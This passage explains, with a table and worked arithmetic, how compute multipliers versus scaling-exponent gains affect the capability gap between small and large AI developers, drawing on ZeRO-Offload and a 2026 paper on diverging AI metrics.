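A multiplier leaves the gap between large and small developers unchanged, while a method whose gain grows with scale widens it. Suppose a small developer has 10^21 FLOP and a large one has 10^26. The table shows each developer's effective compute, measured against an original method with no ceiling. The better exponent comes from the earlier example.

| Methods available to both | Small developer | Large developer | Ratio |
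|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 10^21 | 10^26 | 100,000 |
| Tenfold multiplier | 10^22 | 10^27 | 100,000 |
| Better exponent | 1.8 × 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^28 | 1.8 million |
| Original method with a ceiling at 10^22 | 10^21 | 10^22 | 10 |

The ceiling in the last row nearly eliminates the large developer's advantage. An idea that removes the ceiling does not help the small developer, but it restores the ratio to 100,000.

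Some enabling contributions favour small developers, because they remove limits that only small developers face. ZeRO-Offload, another entry in Barnett's catalogue, moves optimizer data from the GPU into the computer's main memory. This lets a developer with one GPU train models that would not otherwise fit, while a developer with thousands of GPUs could have split that data across them instead.

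*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose training spending grows exponentially with one whose spending stays constant, when both benefit from better chips and shared methods. It shows that whether the gap between them matters in the long run depends on what people want from a model. An idea that improves the scaling exponent has the same effect as faster growth in the first developer's compute. Even so, the two developers eventually converge on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, but the gap can persist or grow on measures without one.

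Two models can look close on one measure and far apart on another. Suppose one makes an error in 1% of steps and the other in 0.1%. On ten-step tasks, they succeed 90% and 99% of the time. But the longest task each completes half the time is about 69 steps for the first and 693 for the second.

By this reasoning, if a rival's effective compute keeps growing, restrictions on its chips delay but do not prevent capabilities for which some fixed level is good enough. Fogelson and colleagues apply the same point to dangers that arise once a model passes a threshold, such as reliably helping a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Small developers would eventually cross that threshold too. Shared efficiency multipliers would get them there sooner, but methods that help only in the largest runs would not. If companies kept their methods secret, small developers would cross the threshold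 later.
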